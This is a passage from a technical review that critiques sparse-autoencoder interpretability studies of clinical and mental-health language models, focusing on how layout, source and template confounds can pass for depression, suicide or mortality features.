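which is about 10 for 100 notes per group and about 31 for 1,000. The correction protects against differences that exist only in the sample. The template really is more common among positive notes at this hospital, so the latent passes, as it should.

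Collecting more notes from the same hospital makes the association more certain, and the search also selects latents that track weaker layout habits. A latent that fires on about half of all notes needs a gap of roughly 10 percentage points between the groups' firing rates to survive the correction with 1,000 notes per group, but only 1 point with 100,000. More data can help if it comes from places with different layout habits, because then the association changes.

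Testing on held-out notes from the same corpus doesn't help, because they are formatted the same way. Devbunova did not use a validation split for her first probe because it would have scored nearly 100% from format alone. Using other layers didn't help either, since the probe mistook reformatted chat messages for tests about equally often in all five layers for which she gives full results.

### What knockoffs guarantee

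*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies a correction that limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected latents that have no association with the label. The Bonferroni correction is stricter because it limits the chance of even one false discovery, so it can miss many real associations.

It does this by giving every latent an artificial twin, called a knockoff. The knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real latents, but the procedure generates them without looking at the labels. A logistic regression then receives all the latents and all the knockoffs, and each latent gets the statistic

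$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is its own weight and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ is the weight of its knockoff. A latent with no association is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of strongly negative statistics therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to luck. For a target rate $q$, the method chooses the smallest threshold $\tau$ at which

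$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\max(1, \#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\})} \le q$$

and keeps the latents with $W_j \ge \tau$.

Enkhbayar tried this on 4,096 movie-review sentences labeled as positive or negative, using the small language model Pythia-70M. The SAE had 32,768 latents, too many for estimating their correlations from so few sentences, so he kept the 512 with the highest average activation. At $q = 0.1$ the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. (By the formula, at most 11 latents can have had a statistic of −0.158 or lower.)

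The procedure limits the average share of false discoveries over many uses, not the share in any one list, so researchers can't report, as Enkhbayar suggests, that at most 10% of the 129 selected latents are false positives. The guarantee also assumes that the knockoffs match the joint distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar draws them from a normal distribution, which only roughly approximates values that are never negative and often exactly zero. A method that limits false positives can also miss real associations, so we can't conclude, as he does, that the other 75% of the 512 are noise or spurious correlations.

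Even if every assumption holds, knockoffs cannot separate a format confound from a real response to the concept. A discovery is false here only if the latent has no true association with the label. The template latent has such an association, but its knockoff, built without the labels, does not. The template latent therefore scores higher than its knockoff and counts as a true discovery.

In the standard theory of knockoffs, a latent also counts as a false discovery if it adds no information about the label once the other latents are known. If another latent captured the diagnosis perfectly, the template latent would add nothing, and the method should usually reject it. But the symptom latent in the table misses 40% of the positive notes, and the template latent can still help identify those. Enkhbayar acknowledges that his method finds statistical associations, which need not be causal,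 and that it doesn't explain what the selected latents represent. His claim that it separates real patterns from spurious correlations holds only for correlations that arise by chance.

### How an SAE can blend a header with a symptom

The template latent detects only one thing, but SAEs can also learn latents that respond partly to a header and partly to a symptom. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied how this happens by training SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they had chosen.

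Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied L0, the average number of latents active at once. Their first experiment used five true features, each with its own direction in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature was present in 40% of the inputs, so an average of two were present at a time. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the four features each picked up a component of the feature they were all correlated with, but not of each other. When the correlations were negative, the four latents picked up a negative component of that feature instead.

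An SAE with too few active latents can reduce its reconstruction error by blending two features that often occur together into one latent. Suppose a header and a symptom each shift the activation by one unit, in perpendicular directions, and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. With a separate latent for each, it reconstructs either one perfectly when only that one is present, but it leaves one out when both are, for a squared error of 1. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions has no error when both are present and a squared error of 0.5 when only one is. If both are present in a share $q$ of the cases where either is, the average squared error is $q$ for the separate latents and $0.5(1-q)$ for the blend, so the blend has the lower error when $q$ is above one third.

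The same thing happened in a larger experiment with 50 features, an average of 11 present at a time, and randomly chosen correlations. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features. Every latent in the SAE was a blend to some degree. An L0 of 18 also produced blends, but many latents were still correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary doesn't minimize the error when L0 is too low, so training moves away from it.

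Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the evidence from these models is indirect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how much the latents' directions overlap, because blends that share a component should overlap more. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, overlap rose sharply when L0 was low, and latents predicted labels best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so blending is probably common in the dictionaries that researchers search. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso caution that their measure is better at ruling out bad values of L0 than at finding the best one.

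A blended latent can do very well in a search. If the template and the symptom were unrelated within each group in the corpus above, a latent that fired on either one would fire on 92% of positive notes and 14.5% of negative ones. Its AUC would be 0.89, higher than that of either clean latent.

Correlations in the SAE's training text, which is often general web text, cause blending. "Chief complaint" and low mood might rarely occur together there, even if they nearly always do in one hospital's notes. A better choice of L0 would reduce blending, but it wouldn't fix the search, because a perfect dictionary could still contain a latent that tracks only the template for the search to select.

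### Rankings by importance

Some researchers rank latents by their effect on the model. They ablate one latent at a time by setting it to zero, then measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. This ranking doesn't use labels, so a link between template and label can't distort it directly. But *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that something else often distorts the ranking.

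Language models produce a few extremely large values, called massive activations, at certain tokens. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the activations. An SAE has to reconstruct this direction, and it can use many different groups of latents whose other components cancel out. Removing one latent from such a group breaks the cancellation and harms the model's predictions, which makes the latent look important.

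Delisle and Tan trained SAEs several times on the same data with different random starting points. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in another run. For 50 latents chosen at random, the number would have been only 19 to 27. They then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In all the affected models, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose, from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, excluding latents aligned with that direction from the ranking worked about as well.

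Two Gemma-2 models showed no such reversal, and neither did SAEs trained with a penalty on the total activity of their latents, as the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs were. The problem seems to have little effect on searches that use labels. When Delisle and Tan selected the 20 latents that carried the most information about a label, removing the dominant direction changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model.

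These results are a good reason to check that a latent recurs in a second SAE, but recurrence doesn't show that the latent's name is correct, since a header detector can recur too.

### Surface cues in "reasoning" features

Ma and colleagues, working outside medicine, made the most thorough attempt to refute features found by a contrast search. They studied latents that supposedly represent reasoning. Researchers usually find these latents by comparing worked-out solutions with other text. But worked-out solutions are also full of phrases like "wait" and "let us consider", so the search would also select a latent that detects these phrases.

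They ran the search in 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset. They took 1,000 texts with written reasoning and 1,000 from a general collection, cut them into pieces of 64 tokens, and used max pooling. In each configuration they kept the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's $d$. In the 14 configurations the paper describes most fully, the average $d$ of these latents was between 0.68 and 1.04. The template latent above, with a $d$ of 1.98, would therefore have been a strong candidate.

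For each latent, they found the tokens on which it was most active and inserted a few of them into texts that contained no reasoning, for example by putting three tokens at the start, scattering them, or inserting short phrases. If the latent represented reasoning, this should have had little effect. Instead, 45% to 90% of the latents in each configuration became more active, counting effects as small as $d = 0.2$ and using whichever insertion worked best for each latent. With a stricter threshold of $d = 0.8$, the range was 23% to 66% in the 14 main configurations.

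They then examined 248 of the latents that had not responded to inserted tokens. They used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each latent detected and write two kinds of counterexample: texts without reasoning that should activate it, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. A text without reasoning counted if it raised the latent's activation above half its maximum on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. After up to ten rounds per latent, Gemini classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of textbook explanations.

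The insertion results are the stronger evidence because they depend only on measured activations. In the second test, the same language model wrote the counterexamples and made the final judgment, and it had many attempts. Few latents of any kind may survive that, so it would help to know how often the procedure rejects a latent for something simple, such as a particular city. The cues were mostly words and phrases, which makes the study a closer parallel to headers and fixed template wording than to bullets or spacing. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents found by contrast, and leave open that a model may represent reasoning across many latents at once.

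They also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour fixed cues. They treat an activation as the sum of a cue of size $a$, which always points in the same direction, and a varied part of typical size $b$, spread at random over $k-1$ other directions. The SAE in this model has a latent for every direction and pays a penalty $\lambda$ on total activity. The penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from the size of each component and sets anything smaller to zero. A large cue loses little, but a part spread over many directions consists of small components that mostly disappear. On average, the squared size of what survives is at most

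$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, with the varied part spread over 900 directions. The cue keeps 90% of its size, while the varied part keeps at most 0.3% of its squared size.

This could explain why a header gets a strong latent while the many ways of describing despair do not. However, the argument assumes that the varied part has no direction shared across texts. If a language model has a single direction for depressed mood that all such descriptions activate, the penalty would not discourage a latent for that direction, just as it does not discourage one for the cue.

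## Do published depression and suicide features track symptoms?

A language model may have a single direction for depressed mood, and researchers can look for it without an SAE, as Zhu and colleagues did with their three symptom vectors. They found an effect of layout in their pilot run and tried to remove it, so their study also shows how much such a precaution achieves. Their vectors do seem to track something about symptoms, and the evidence is most convincing for bodily ones. But symptom and source are correlated in their test texts, which makes it hard to separate the two, and three other searches for features of depression or suicide have similar problems.

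### A pilot effect without a number

The symptom vectors come from 51 short excerpts from the diagnostic manuals DSM-5 and ICD-10, the rating scales HAM-D and MADRS, the PHQ-9 questionnaire, and PROCEED, a set of outcomes that matter to patients with depression. One psychiatrist sorted the excerpts into 19 about mood (which here includes guilt and poor concentration), 24 about somatic, or bodily, symptoms such as poor sleep, and 8 about suicidality. A second psychiatrist checked the result.

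PROCEED stood apart from the other sources in the pilot. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its bullet-point lists, but they give no distance or test result for the effect, and they don't report putting another instrument's items into bullets to see whether those would move too. Their explanation is plausible, but PROCEED's content might also have helped set it apart, since it covers complaints that the other instruments leave out, such as a lost sense of humour and an altered sense of time.

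Precision Neurotherapeutics Lab's *Selected Mechanistic Interpretability Tools Showcase*, a web page from the same research group, gives some indirect support. It covers a smaller model, Gemma-2-2b, and texts written as prose. The closest pair were the somatic descriptions from HAM-D and PROCEED, which fits the idea that bullets had kept PROCEED apart. But these two texts also share a style, since both go through the symptoms under short titles and use phrases like "some people". The furthest pair were PHQ-9's descriptions of somatic symptoms and suicidality, which differ in length as well as symptom. The first has more than 100 words and the second has 14.

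### What the rewriting left in place

Claude Opus 4 rewrote the texts into third-person prose, and Zhu and colleagues reviewed the results. The rewriting changed pronouns, dropped severity ratings and turned PROCEED's fragments into sentences. Zhu and colleagues call these edits minimal but still list the rewriting as a possible confound, because using another language model may have introduced a bias.

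The published rewrites also contain regularities that the rewriting failed to remove or may have created. Zhu and colleagues don't mention them, but they can be counted in the paper's supplement. All 11 of HAM-D's somatic items begin with "The person", while all four of its mood items begin with "They". Across the six instruments, 11 of the 24 somatic excerpts and none of the 19 mood excerpts begin with "The person". A detector of that opening would separate the two groups with an AUC of 0.73. Some of these items are only about ten words long, so the opening makes up a fair part of an average over their tokens.

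Item titles may also have survived the rewriting. The paper's example of a rewritten HAM-D item starts with "Delayed Insomnia:", and the supplement gives a title to each of HAM-D's mood and somatic items but to none of PHQ-9's. If the titles were part of the input, the rewritten items still differed in layout between instruments.

PROCEED also has more influence on the mood vector than its three excerpts suggest. The excerpts are long lists of complaints and supply about 43% of the mood group's words. Zhu and colleagues define each symptom vector as the centroid of all the activations in a group, which suggests that every token counts equally. If so, the mood vector depends heavily on the one instrument that had differed from the others. PROCEED is still unusual in its length and coverage, even with the bullets removed.

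The suicidality vector, by contrast, is based on too little text, only about 200 words. One of its eight excerpts describes "thoughts related to their desire to continue living", which is at best an ambiguous description of suicidality.

### Why layer 21

To choose a layer, Zhu and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of excerpts at the model's input and after each of its 62 layers. They then used a method called PERMANOVA to compare the differences between symptom groups with the differences inside them:

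$$\text{pseudo-}F = \frac{\text{between-group variation}/(g-1)}{\text{within-group variation}/(n-g)}$$

Here $g$ is the number of groups (3) and $n$ is the number of excerpts (51). The value can also be high when one group is more spread out than the others, so they excluded layers where a second test found unequal spread.

Zhu and colleagues tried four distance measures, each with and without scaling the activations to the same length. Three of the unscaled measures peaked at layer 21, where the highest pseudo-F was 6.91. The other five combinations peaked between layers 35 and 40. They preferred layer 21 because three measures peaked there and the groups had clearly similar spreads at that layer.

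The agreement between the three measures is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because all three depend on the length of the activation vectors. With the lengths scaled, each measure peaked at layer 35 instead. A pseudo-F of 6.91 means symptom group accounts for about 22% of the variation between excerpts. Some of that could come from differences between the instruments, because HAM-D supplies 11 of the 24 somatic excerpts but only 4 of the 19 mood excerpts and 1 of the 8 on suicidality.

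The same statistic could have measured the pilot effect. Computing it with the excerpts grouped by instrument instead of symptom, before and after the rewriting, would have shown how strongly the instruments separated at first and how much of that separation remained.

### Three nearly parallel vectors

For a new passage, Zhu and colleagues average the activations over its tokens to get a vector $c(x)$. They then find the mixture of the three symptom vectors that comes closest to it:

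$$c(x) \approx \beta_{\text{mood}}\,v_{\text{mood}} + \beta_{\text{somatic}}\,v_{\text{somatic}} + \beta_{\text{suicidality}}\,v_{\text{suicidality}}$$

The three coefficients are the passage's symptom scores. They are hard to estimate because the symptom vectors point in almost the same direction. The condition number, which measures this overlap, is 1 for perpendicular vectors of equal length and about 14,600 here.

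A small example shows the effect of the overlap. Suppose two symptom vectors are $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, which have a condition number of only 100. A passage at $(10, 1)$ has coefficients 1 and 0. Moving the passage to $(10, 3)$, a distance of a fifth of its length, changes the coefficients to 2 and −1. A difference in register that moved the passage this way would change the coefficients just as a difference in symptoms would.

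Zhu and colleagues handle the overlap with a pseudoinverse, which they say gives a stable set of axes. But they also explain that a pseudoinverse is identical to the ordinary inverse whenever the ordinary inverse exists, and it exists here because the condition number is finite. The coefficients therefore remain just as sensitive unless the software discards the smallest component.

The coefficients also depend on one another. In the small example, they add up to 1 for every passage whose first number is 10. The study's median coefficients also add up to nearly 1, with sums between 0.91 and 1.01 in all six groups of excerpts. A passage with a higher coefficient on one axis therefore has to have a lower one on another, so the three axes don't provide separate confirmations.

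### The held-out texts and where they came from

The main test used 423 excerpts that were not used to build the vectors. They came from William Styron's memoir *Darkness Visible* (57), the *Handbook of Depression* (172) and ReDSM5, a set of Reddit posts in which a psychologist had marked symptoms (194). The two books had 141 mood passages but far fewer on the other symptoms, so Zhu and colleagues added randomly chosen Reddit posts to the smaller groups until each had 141 excerpts. This linked symptom to source, because all the mood excerpts came from the books and all the Reddit posts were in the other groups. The coefficients in the table are medians.

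| Symptom group | From books | From Reddit | Mood coefficient | Somatic coefficient | Suicidality coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | 141 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Somatic | 53 | 88 | −0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Suicidality | 35 | 106 | −0.74 | 0.34 | 1.40 |

In each coefficient column, the matching group has the highest median. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors generalise from clinical instruments to ordinary descriptions. They don't discuss the differences in source between the groups, which could produce much of the pattern. A detector of Reddit posts would separate the suicidality excerpts from the mood excerpts with an AUC of 0.88. As the share of Reddit posts rises across the groups from 0% to 62% to 75%, the mood coefficient falls and the suicidality coefficient rises, as they would if both responded only to source.

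A simple difference between books and Reddit can't explain the somatic column. The suicidality group has more Reddit posts than the somatic group, but its somatic coefficient is less than half as large. This column is therefore the best evidence in the study that a vector responds to symptom content, or at least to the topic of sleep, appetite and fatigue.

The rewriting reduces the difference between sources but doesn't remove it. It put the memoir and the Reddit posts into the third person, but a rewritten sentence of Styron's still contains "the dungeons of their spirit", and a rewritten handbook sentence still refers to "biased processing of emotional material". The published results pool the sources. Comparing symptoms within each source would be more informative, and the existing excerpts would allow it, since Reddit alone has 88 somatic and 106 suicidality posts and the handbook has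 passages on all three symptoms.

All three groups of excerpts score highest on the suicidality axis. The mood excerpts, for example, have a median of 0.85 on that axis and −0.08 on the mood axis, so a tool that reported each text's largest coefficient would probably flag a typical description of low mood as suicidal. The results support comparing groups of texts on one axis, but not reading one person's symptom profile from the three coefficients, which Zhu and colleagues hope to do eventually.

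In the clinical excerpts used to build the vectors, the mood group scored highest on mood, with a median of 0.77. The profile changed with the kind of text. Sensitivity to register would explain this, but so might a suicidality vector built from too little text. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

### One score for depression

Zhu and colleagues also propose a single score for deciding whether a text is depressive enough for the symptom coefficients to be meaningful. The score is the cosine similarity between the passage's average activation and the general depression vector. The contrast texts for that vector were nine cheerful excerpts, including Chinese poems, Tolstoy, a Kennedy speech and the US Constitution. This mix was meant to make the separation reflect emotional tone and not genre.

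Zhu and colleagues compared the 423 held-out excerpts with 423 entries from HappyDB, a collection of happy moments described by crowdworkers. The AUC was 0.789. All scores fell between about 0.18 and 0.25 and the two groups overlapped a lot, so the researchers say the score isn't reliable for single excerpts.

They also argue that the score measures degrees of emotional tone, not just which corpus a text comes from, because the medians fall in the expected order: 0.231 for the clinical excerpts, 0.229 for the held-out excerpts, 0.218 for the happy moments and 0.197 for the cheerful texts. But the clinical and cheerful texts define the two ends of the vector, so they would almost certainly come first and last whatever the vector captured. Only the order of the two middle groups is informative, and clinical style would explain that order as well as mood would. The handbook supplies 172 of the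 423 held-out excerpts and none of the happy moments, so a detector of handbook prose would separate these two groups with an AUC of 0.70.

The highest-scoring happy moment was "Their sore throat cleared up". Zhu and colleagues point out that it is emotionally neutral, but it also mentions a bodily symptom. Though only one example, it suggests that the vector may partly respond to talk of illness. Separate scores for Styron's memoir would help here, since the memoir is about depression but isn't written like a textbook.

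Zhu and colleagues mostly state different limits. They merged nine symptoms into three groups because they had too few excerpts to keep them separate, and they tested only one model. They consider the most important limit to be that agreement with clinicians' labels is not clinical validity, since they checked nothing against diagnoses or treatment outcomes. They also tested the vectors only on rewritten text, so nobody knows what coefficients the same passages would get in their original layout and register. A clinic that wanted to use the method on patients' own words would have to rewrite them first or test the vectors on unedited text.

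### Suicide prompts against homicide prompts

An earlier study, *pSAE-chiatry* (2024), used SAEs to search Gemma-2-2B for features related to psychiatric emergencies. A single researcher with psychiatric expertise identified 29 features related to suicide and 42 related to sadness. In the control comparison, a suicide feature activated more strongly on prompts about suicide than on prompts about homicide.

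Homicide was a good contrast because it also involves death and violence, so a feature for violent death in general should have responded to both subjects. But the abstract describes no test that varied the layout. If the two sets of prompts had the same layout, a pure format detector would have had the same value on both, and the result would rule it out. The result still wouldn't show that the feature responds to suicidal thoughts in a hospital note or a forum post, or distinguish a feature for suicidal intent from one for the word "suicide".

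The study found no features for mania or paranoia and describes this as a possible gap in the model's ability to handle such symptoms. But the model may represent these symptoms well even if the SAEs had no separate latent for them.

### The same questions for everyone

Onysk and Huys (2025), in *Objective quantification of mood states using large language models*, asked people to describe their symptoms in their own words and then to fill in the PHQ-9. In a later, expanded version of the study, they used the answers of 706 people to train a supervised SAE, which has to predict questionnaire scores as well as rebuild activations. Each participant answered eight open questions, one for each PHQ-9 item except the one on suicidal thoughts. Onysk and Huys recorded the activation just after each answer and averaged the eight into one vector $h$. The training objective was

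$$L = \|\hat{h} - h\|^2 + \lambda\|s\|_1 + \|q - y\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{9}\Big(\sum_j q_j - \sum_j y_j\Big)^2$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt vector, $s$ the values of the latents, $q$ the nine predicted item scores and $y$ the participant's actual scores. The last two terms penalise errors on single items and on the total.

Onysk and Huys held format constant during training. Every participant answered the same questions, so a latent that responded only to layout would have had the same value for all of them and couldn't have predicted their scores. This is an advantage over a corpus that takes its positive and negative texts from different sources. Answer length could still vary with depression, although everyone had the same 30-word minimum and time limit.

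The design resembles the "Mirror" evaluations, in which a model reads the same answers that produced the depression score. It is a milder case, because participants first described their symptoms and then rated them in a separate questionnaire. None of the written questions asked about suicidal thoughts, so the SAE had to predict the score for that item mostly from what people wrote about sleep, mood or self-worth. A high predicted score means that a text resembles the answers of people who report suicidal thoughts, but the text itself may not mention any.

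In a second experiment, Onysk and Huys applied their SAE, which had been trained on answers to questions, to diary entries. The 553 participants in the final sample listened to fictional diary entries with either a high or a low mood, retyped them from memory, and then wrote the continuations that the SAE scored. The score for "Feeling down, depressed, or hopeless" separated the two groups by about 21 standard errors, so it can also rank diary texts by mood.

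Of the tests in these four studies, this one comes closest to varying the format. But Onysk and Huys made the diaries from answers collected in the first experiment, so some of the wording may have been in the SAE's training data. They also compared one diary with another, so the test doesn't show whether the same symptom would get the same score in a diary and in an answer to a question. Someone would need to know this before applying one alarm threshold to both.

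At the end of the experiment, the participants described their mood and energy again, this time more positively, and their scores were lower than for their first descriptions. A feature that tracks the symptoms expressed in a text should show this drop. However, the first descriptions were two separate answers and the new one was a single text, so the layout had also changed.

### Synthetic posts against real ones

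In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) trained two versions of the small language model ALBERT to detect suicidal thoughts in social media posts. They trained one version on Reddit posts by people at different levels of suicide risk, and a second on a mixture of such posts and synthetic ones, which ChatGPT had written to cover topics rare in the original data, such as immigration. They then trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on both models to see whether the second represented these topics more distinctly.

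For each topic, Ghanadian and colleagues averaged the latents' values over posts on that topic and over unrelated baseline posts, then computed the cosine distance between the two averages. The distance was larger in the second model for 11 of 13 topics. It rose from 0.18 to 0.51 for relationship problems and from 0.015 to 0.199 for immigration. They conclude that the added posts gave the model clearer representations of these risk factors.

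The comparison has a confound that the paper doesn't list among its limitations. The posts on each topic were synthetic, while the baseline posts came from real Reddit users, so topic and authorship changed together. Only the second model had trained on synthetic posts of this kind, so it may have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style, which would increase the distance for nearly every topic.

Style alone can't explain all the results, because the distances vary widely between topics. In the second model they range from 0.125 for education to 0.824 for unemployment, even though the posts on both topics are synthetic. Something specific to each topic must also contribute, whether it is the meaning of the posts or phrases that ChatGPT repeated when writing about that topic.

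The names of the latents need similar caution. Ghanadian and colleagues named each latent after the topic on which its average value was highest. Some topic always has the highest average, so even a latent that detected paragraph breaks would get the name of the topic with the most breaks. They note that this mapping is only descriptive, that SAE latents may still mix several signals, and that cosine distance doesn't show what affects the model's predictions.

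Ghanadian and colleagues did not vary format. A baseline of synthetic posts about harmless subjects, written by the same model to similar instructions, would remove the difference in authorship. But the latents would still be named after circumstances such as unemployment or family trouble, which many people write about without being suicidal. If the latents distinguished the suicide-related posts from this baseline, that would show only that the model separates topics. Showing that it represents suicidal thoughts would require a different comparison.

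## What do format features do in models trained on hospital notes?

The studies of depression and suicide tried to keep layout out of their texts, held it constant or ignored it. Mu and Chen instead looked for latents that respond to layout in models that predict deaths from hospital notes, and removed the ones they found. Their method, CAST (Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning), helps some of the models but not others. At least one of the latents that CAST keeps is probably a header detector, so the names given to the remaining latents also need checking.

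### The notes and the models

The notes come from MIMIC-IV, a dataset drawn from the electronic records of one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center (*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, 2023). Mu and Chen used 49,832 discharge notes, of which about 1,830 (3.7%) belong to patients who died within 30 days of leaving.

The dataset leaves out patients who died in hospital or went to a hospice. This matters because clinicians write discharge notes at the end of the stay. *ClinicRealm*, a benchmark of clinical prediction tasks, warns that such notes reveal the answer when the task is to predict death in hospital. A field that records where the patient went next could be enough to reveal it.

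Mu and Chen studied two clinical language models, ClinicalBERT, which reads up to 512 tokens at a time, and Clinical-Longformer, which reads up to 4,096. They split longer notes into overlapping chunks. They then trained three types of SAE on activations from 200,000 MIMIC notes, each with 8,192 latents and a limit of 64 active latents per token. TopK keeps the 64 largest values at each token, BatchTopK applies the same limit on average across a batch, and Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the large one.

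### Choosing latents and subtracting them

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, named each latent based on the ten contexts that activated it most. It described what the contexts had in common, assigned one of seven categories, and classified the concept as related or unrelated to death within 30 days. Mu and Chen ran this three times and suppressed a latent only if the model labeled it a formatting or de-identification artifact in all three runs and never labeled it mortality-related. Of the latents flagged as artifacts in at least one run, between 44% and 51% met this standard.

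Some of the suppressed latents detect line breaks, semicolons between list items, or the point where a "response" section ends and a "plan" section begins. Others respond to ticked boxes or de-identification placeholders.

For the activation $h_t$ of token $t$, CAST computes

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t - \sum_{j \in A} f_j(h_t)\, W^{dec}_j$$

where $A$ is the set of suppressed latents, $f_j(h_t)$ is the value of latent $j$ and $W^{dec}_j$ is its direction. If the line-break latent has the value 3 on some token, CAST subtracts three times its direction from that token's activation. The layers up to this point stay frozen, while the later layers train on the altered activations.

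Everything else in the activation stays, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Mu and Chen chose this so that clinical information missing from the dictionary wouldn't be lost. But layout information can also survive in the unreconstructed part, or in latents outside $A$, and the later layers can learn to use it. A probe trained to detect a header from $\tilde{h}_t$ would show how much is left.

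### What the subtraction gained

Mu and Chen compared CAST with ordinary fine-tuning of the same later layers. They also tried deleting the visible artifacts from the notes before training, which needs no SAE. The table gives the AUC for predicting death on the MIMIC-IV test notes.

| Model and layer | Fine-tuning | Artifacts deleted from text | CAST, TopK | CAST, BatchTopK | CAST, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
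| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.843 | 0.838 |
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.841 | 0.842 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.865 | 0.864 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

The largest gain is in the top row, where the TopK version raised the AUC from 0.832 to 0.858. Deleting the artifacts from the text did nearly as well in that row. All six ClinicalBERT versions of CAST beat fine-tuning, but five of the six Clinical-Longformer versions scored slightly below it.

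Deletion was less reliable, since it lowered the AUC in the other three rows. Besides changing the layout, it shortens the notes, so they break into chunks at different places. Some researchers routinely clean notes this way. *CURA* (2026), another study of risk prediction from MIMIC-IV, removed long runs of underscores, normalised the spacing and discarded unreadable characters before modelling.

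To see whether the differences could be due to the choice of test patients, Mu and Chen drew 10,000 resamples of the test set and compared eight versions of CAST (TopK and Matryoshka) with fine-tuning on each. AUC improved at the 5% level in four of the eight versions. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when deaths are rare, did not improve at that level in any of them. For Clinical-Longformer at layer 11 with the Matryoshka SAE, CAST had a lower AUC than fine-tuning in nearly every resample (one-sided p = 0.998 for an improvement).

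F1 shows a larger advantage, but most of it depends on the threshold. CAST's F1 was better at the 5% level in five of the eight comparisons when every model raised an alarm at a predicted probability of 0.5, but in none when each model used the threshold that had worked best on separate validation notes. Training weighted the rare deaths about 26 times as heavily as survivals, which pushed predicted probabilities far above the true rate, and CAST reduced this excess in most versions. Mu and Chen report this reduction as better calibration, measured partly by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome. CAST's best (lowest) score was 0.051, but a model that gave every patient the same 3.6% risk would score 0.035, so even the best version's probabilities were not usable without correction.

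The resampling doesn't measure variation between training runs, because every run used the same random seed. Other results in the study suggest how large that variation might be. Ordinary fine-tuning of ClinicalBERT gave an AUC of 0.842, 0.825 and 0.832 when the first 4, 8 and 11 layers were frozen, with no steady trend. The TopK version at layer 11 ranged from 0.850 to 0.858 across five combinations of dictionary size and sparsity, and the table reports the highest of the five. The gap of 0.003 between CAST and deleting the artifacts is smaller than either spread, so the study doesn't show which of them works better at that layer.

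Mu and Chen also tested whether it matters which latents are blocked. At layer 11 of ClinicalBERT, they blocked either artifact latents or the same number of mortality-related ones. Blocking the artifact latents gave better predictions than fine-tuning, while blocking the mortality-related ones made predictions worse. So the labels help identify which latents can be blocked without harming predictions. They could still be wrong about what individual latents detect, because blocking a useful header detector would also harm predictions, even if it were labeled mortality-related. The two sets also weren't necessarily equally active, and blocking a latent that fires on every line removes more activity than blocking one that fires once per note. Blocking random latents with similar activity would be a stronger control.

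### Another test set from the same hospital

The models trained on MIMIC-IV also predicted deaths from 42,548 notes in MIMIC-III, an older collection. The results look similar, and eight of 12 versions had a higher AUC than fine-tuning. For the TopK version of ClinicalBERT at layer 11, AUC rose from 0.826 to 0.842.

This is weak evidence that CAST would help at another hospital, which was the reason for suppressing artifacts. Both collections come from Beth Israel Deaconess, and 120,000 of the 200,000 notes used to train the SAEs came from MIMIC-III. The two language models had also been trained on MIMIC text. Mu and Chen acknowledge that the data come from a single institution and say they don't regard MIMIC-III as a test of distribution shift.

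The two collections do differ in how they mark removed names and dates, which matters for CAST. In MIMIC-III, each is replaced by a tag giving its type, such as "First Name" with a number. In MIMIC-IV, each is replaced by three underscores, according to PhysioNet, which hosts the data. The three de-identification latents that Mu and Chen give as examples all respond to MIMIC-III tags for names, titles and dates. These tags shouldn't occur in the MIMIC-IV notes that produced the main results, so subtracting such a latent there would change little unless it also fires on something else.

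An SAE trained mostly on MIMIC-III would learn these latents because the tags that replace identifiers are common in its training data. *Towards the Creation of a Large Corpus of Synthetically-Identified Clinical Notes* (2018) counted over 12.5 million replaced identifiers among nearly 500 million tokens in MIMIC-III, or about one in every 40. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) adds that a tokenizer usually breaks each tag into several pieces.

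With the TopK SAE, CAST's advantage was smaller on MIMIC-III, where the tags appear, in three of the four combinations of model and layer. We would expect a larger advantage there if removing tag latents were important. The differences are small, but they give no sign that the tags did much harm. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* also found little effect when it trained three versions of a model: one with a special token for each type of tag, one with the tags left alone, and one with realistic invented names and dates in their place. These versions scored 0.800, 0.803 and 0.802 on one clinical text benchmark.

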